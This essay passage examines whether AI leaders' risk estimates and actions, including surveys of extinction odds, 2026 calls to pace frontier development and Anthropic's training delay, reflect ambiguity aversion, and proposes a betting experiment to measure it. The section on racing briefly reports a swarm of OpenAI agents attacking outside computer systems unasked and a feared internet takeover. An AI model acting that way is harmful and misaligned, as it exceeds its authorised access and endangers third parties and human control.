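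The extinction probabilities that AI leaders quote are not known odds. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) argues that no data support them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives a figure of 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess". So people who quote a number may be just as aware of the ambiguity as those who refuse to.

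Amodei's range of 10% to 25%, like the ranges managers give in surveys, does not reveal an attitude to ambiguity, because he could be planning for either end. He may also have given a range only to speak carefully.

Amodei also disputes that there is a fixed chance to estimate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the comparison of AI development to rolling dice and says the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this rather than arguing for it. But if Amodei believes it, he could be strongly averse to ambiguity and still build AI, because he would expect careful building to reduce the danger, whereas nobody could change the odds of most of the bets in the experiments.

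### How far AI researchers disagree

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Individual estimates ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

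LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer figures. LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asked experts in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. These are the median answers:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
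| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

How a survey divides up the danger also seems to affect experts' estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks one at a time. They gave 18 of them each a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 if nothing changed. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. Yet LEAP's experts gave at most a 25% chance that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2031.

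The risks surely overlap, and the two surveys asked different people about different things. But options traders also gave the parts of an event a higher total probability than the whole, and AI experts may well do the same.

Surveys of what researchers want are also hard to interpret. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favour slowing or stopping the most advanced AI. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers no, based on an earlier survey of over 4,000 researchers. Both can be right, since people may want to slow AI down for reasons other than extinction.

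Leaders who press ahead might simply expect more from AI than other people do. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic about AI progress, while AI experts, superforecasters and the public had all underestimated it. These forecasts reflect beliefs about how fast AI improves, not attitudes to ambiguity. A leader who is nearly right about the pace may still be badly wrong about the chance of winning a race or avoiding a disaster.

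### Racing and holding back

AI companies have kept competing while warning about the danger. In July 2026, 1,171 of their employees asked the US government to support an international effort to work out ways to pace AI development. They wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic has sold shares to the public, and Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

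Amodei nevertheless called for a slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet, but did not say how likely this was.

Altman agreed that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC7 Los Angeles, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was absurd to keep racing at all costs (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Musk and Hassabis also backed the call for a slowdown, but the Trump administration rejected it.

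Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that restraint costs a company money.

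Governments have taken smaller steps. In September, the United States announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. After talks with President Xi in November, Trump said the two countries had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

All of this conduct has possible explanations that don't involve an attitude to ambiguity:

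| Conduct | Beliefs | Risk attitude | Commercial incentive | Public relations | Fear of a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies keep building | They expect to win, or to build more safely than others | They would take the same gamble at known odds | Better models attract customers and capital | Leading the field brings prestige | Others would take the lead |
| Anthropic delays training | Extra safety work will reduce the danger | It would pay to reduce a known danger | Customers may value caution | It looks responsible | Six weeks costs little of its lead |
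| Amodei proposes legal limits | AI that improves AI is dangerous | He would limit a known danger too | Rules may burden smaller competitors | It answers public alarm | The law would bind other American companies |
| Other leaders back a slowdown | They now think disaster more likely | They dislike large gambles | Supporting it costs little | It answers public alarm | Nobody could pull ahead |
| The US government rejects a slowdown | It thinks the fears are exaggerated | It accepts a gamble for a large prize | AI investment helps the economy | It looks strong | China might catch up |
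| The US and China discuss guardrails | Both expect more incidents | Both would insure against a known danger | Calmer relations help trade | A summit needs results | Each learns about the other |

Critics favour some of these explanations. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of an apocalypse distracts from present harms while executives get rich. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour.

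Differences in belief can also explain sharp disagreements about what to do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible and then negotiations with China, believing that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead would allow. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. These beliefs could lead them to disagree even if their attitudes to ambiguity were identical.

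Even with every other explanation ruled out, a delay would say little about ambiguity aversion. Suppose a delay lowers the believed chance of disaster from p to q. A leader whose matching probabilities follow the usual straight line counts the benefit as

(c + s·p) − (c + s·q) = s·(p − q)

For a given level of insensitivity, the aversion index b affects only c, which cancels out. With a = 0.4, a fall from 10% to 9% counts as 0.6 percentage points whether the leader is averse or seeking. If a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, a delay that lowers its chance by this much is worth 6 units to this leader and 10 to a neutral one. If the delay itself does 8 units of harm, only the neutral leader would favor it. But a neutral leader who expected the delay to lower the chance by just 0.6 points would also refuse it, so the decision also doesn't show whether a leader is insensitive or expects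 the delay to reduce the risk by less.

Ambiguity aversion could matter if the delay also made the odds clearer, for example by giving outside evaluators time to test a model. Ambiguity-neutral leaders would also value that information if it might change their plans.

Spending is just as hard to interpret. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei discussed whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power, given how soon he expected extremely capable AI. A company that spends less than its forecasts seem to justify may be ambiguity averse, or it may want to avoid bankruptcy if those forecasts are off by a year.

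### A test that could separate them

Researchers could measure ambiguity attitudes directly with a belief hedge on AI events. For example, they could take the top score on a named public benchmark six months from now and divide all possible scores into ten bands. Whatever a participant believes, the probabilities of the ten bands must average 10%, so the test can measure attitudes at the low probabilities that matter most in an unlikely bid for dominance. Bets on "any band but this one" would win with an average probability of 90%.

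Asking about all ten bands would take too many questions for busy people. But if the researchers assigned each participant bands at random, the group's average belief would still be about 10%. Each person could then answer four questions. They would compare a bet on known odds with a bet that the outcome falls inside a band, and with a bet that it falls outside, once to win money and once to avoid losing money they had received at the start. Finding each matching probability takes about four choices, or 16 in all. If answers to a question had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 200 participants would be enough to estimate the average to within about 3 points.

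An ambiguity-neutral group would have an average matching probability of 10% for single bands. A group with a = 0.4 and b = 0 would average 26%, so it would seek ambiguity for gains and avoid it for losses. Under maxmin, the average should be at most 10% for gains and at least 10% for losses.

The design deals with the other explanations as follows:

- Beliefs, including any inside knowledge, and attitudes to risk drop out, as in other belief hedges.
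- Private answers for personal prizes leave little room for public relations or the company's commercial interests.
- No rival gains from a participant's choice. A separate set of bets, on when a rival company will release its next model, could show whether rivalry changes the attitude.

Participants should also value a draw with a known 10% chance. Anyone who also treats that chance as if it were 26% is probably answering carelessly. The bands need to look about equally likely, because the straight line stops fitting near zero and anyone nearly sure of one band would distort the average. Participants should not bet on results they can influence, such as their own company's release date.

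The researchers could test whether insensitivity reflects perceived ambiguity by using a method from *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*. Participants in that experiment gave their best guess of a probability and then said how precise it was, which produced a range. This range could be compared with the same person's bets, unlike a range given in a newspaper interview.

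LEAP already surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public about dated events, so a similar panel could add the bets and compare the groups. Company staff and officials are harder to recruit, but researchers have recruited actuaries and climate negotiators at their conferences. The sample should include people who have left AI companies over safety, because those who stay may be the least troubled by unknown odds.

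Heads of companies are the hardest to test. There are too few of them for a group average, and a €200 prize would be too small to motivate them. A large donation to a charity of their choice might work, although people tend to be more ambiguity averse when they act for others. Nobody could collect on a bet on extinction, so the test would have to use small losses. In the Dutch survey, ambiguity aversion carried over fully from share prices to the weather, but insensitivity carried over only partly. AI leaders' aversion in small bets might therefore be a fair guide to their aversion in larger ones, but their insensitivity, and so their readiness to take a long shot, would be harder to predict.
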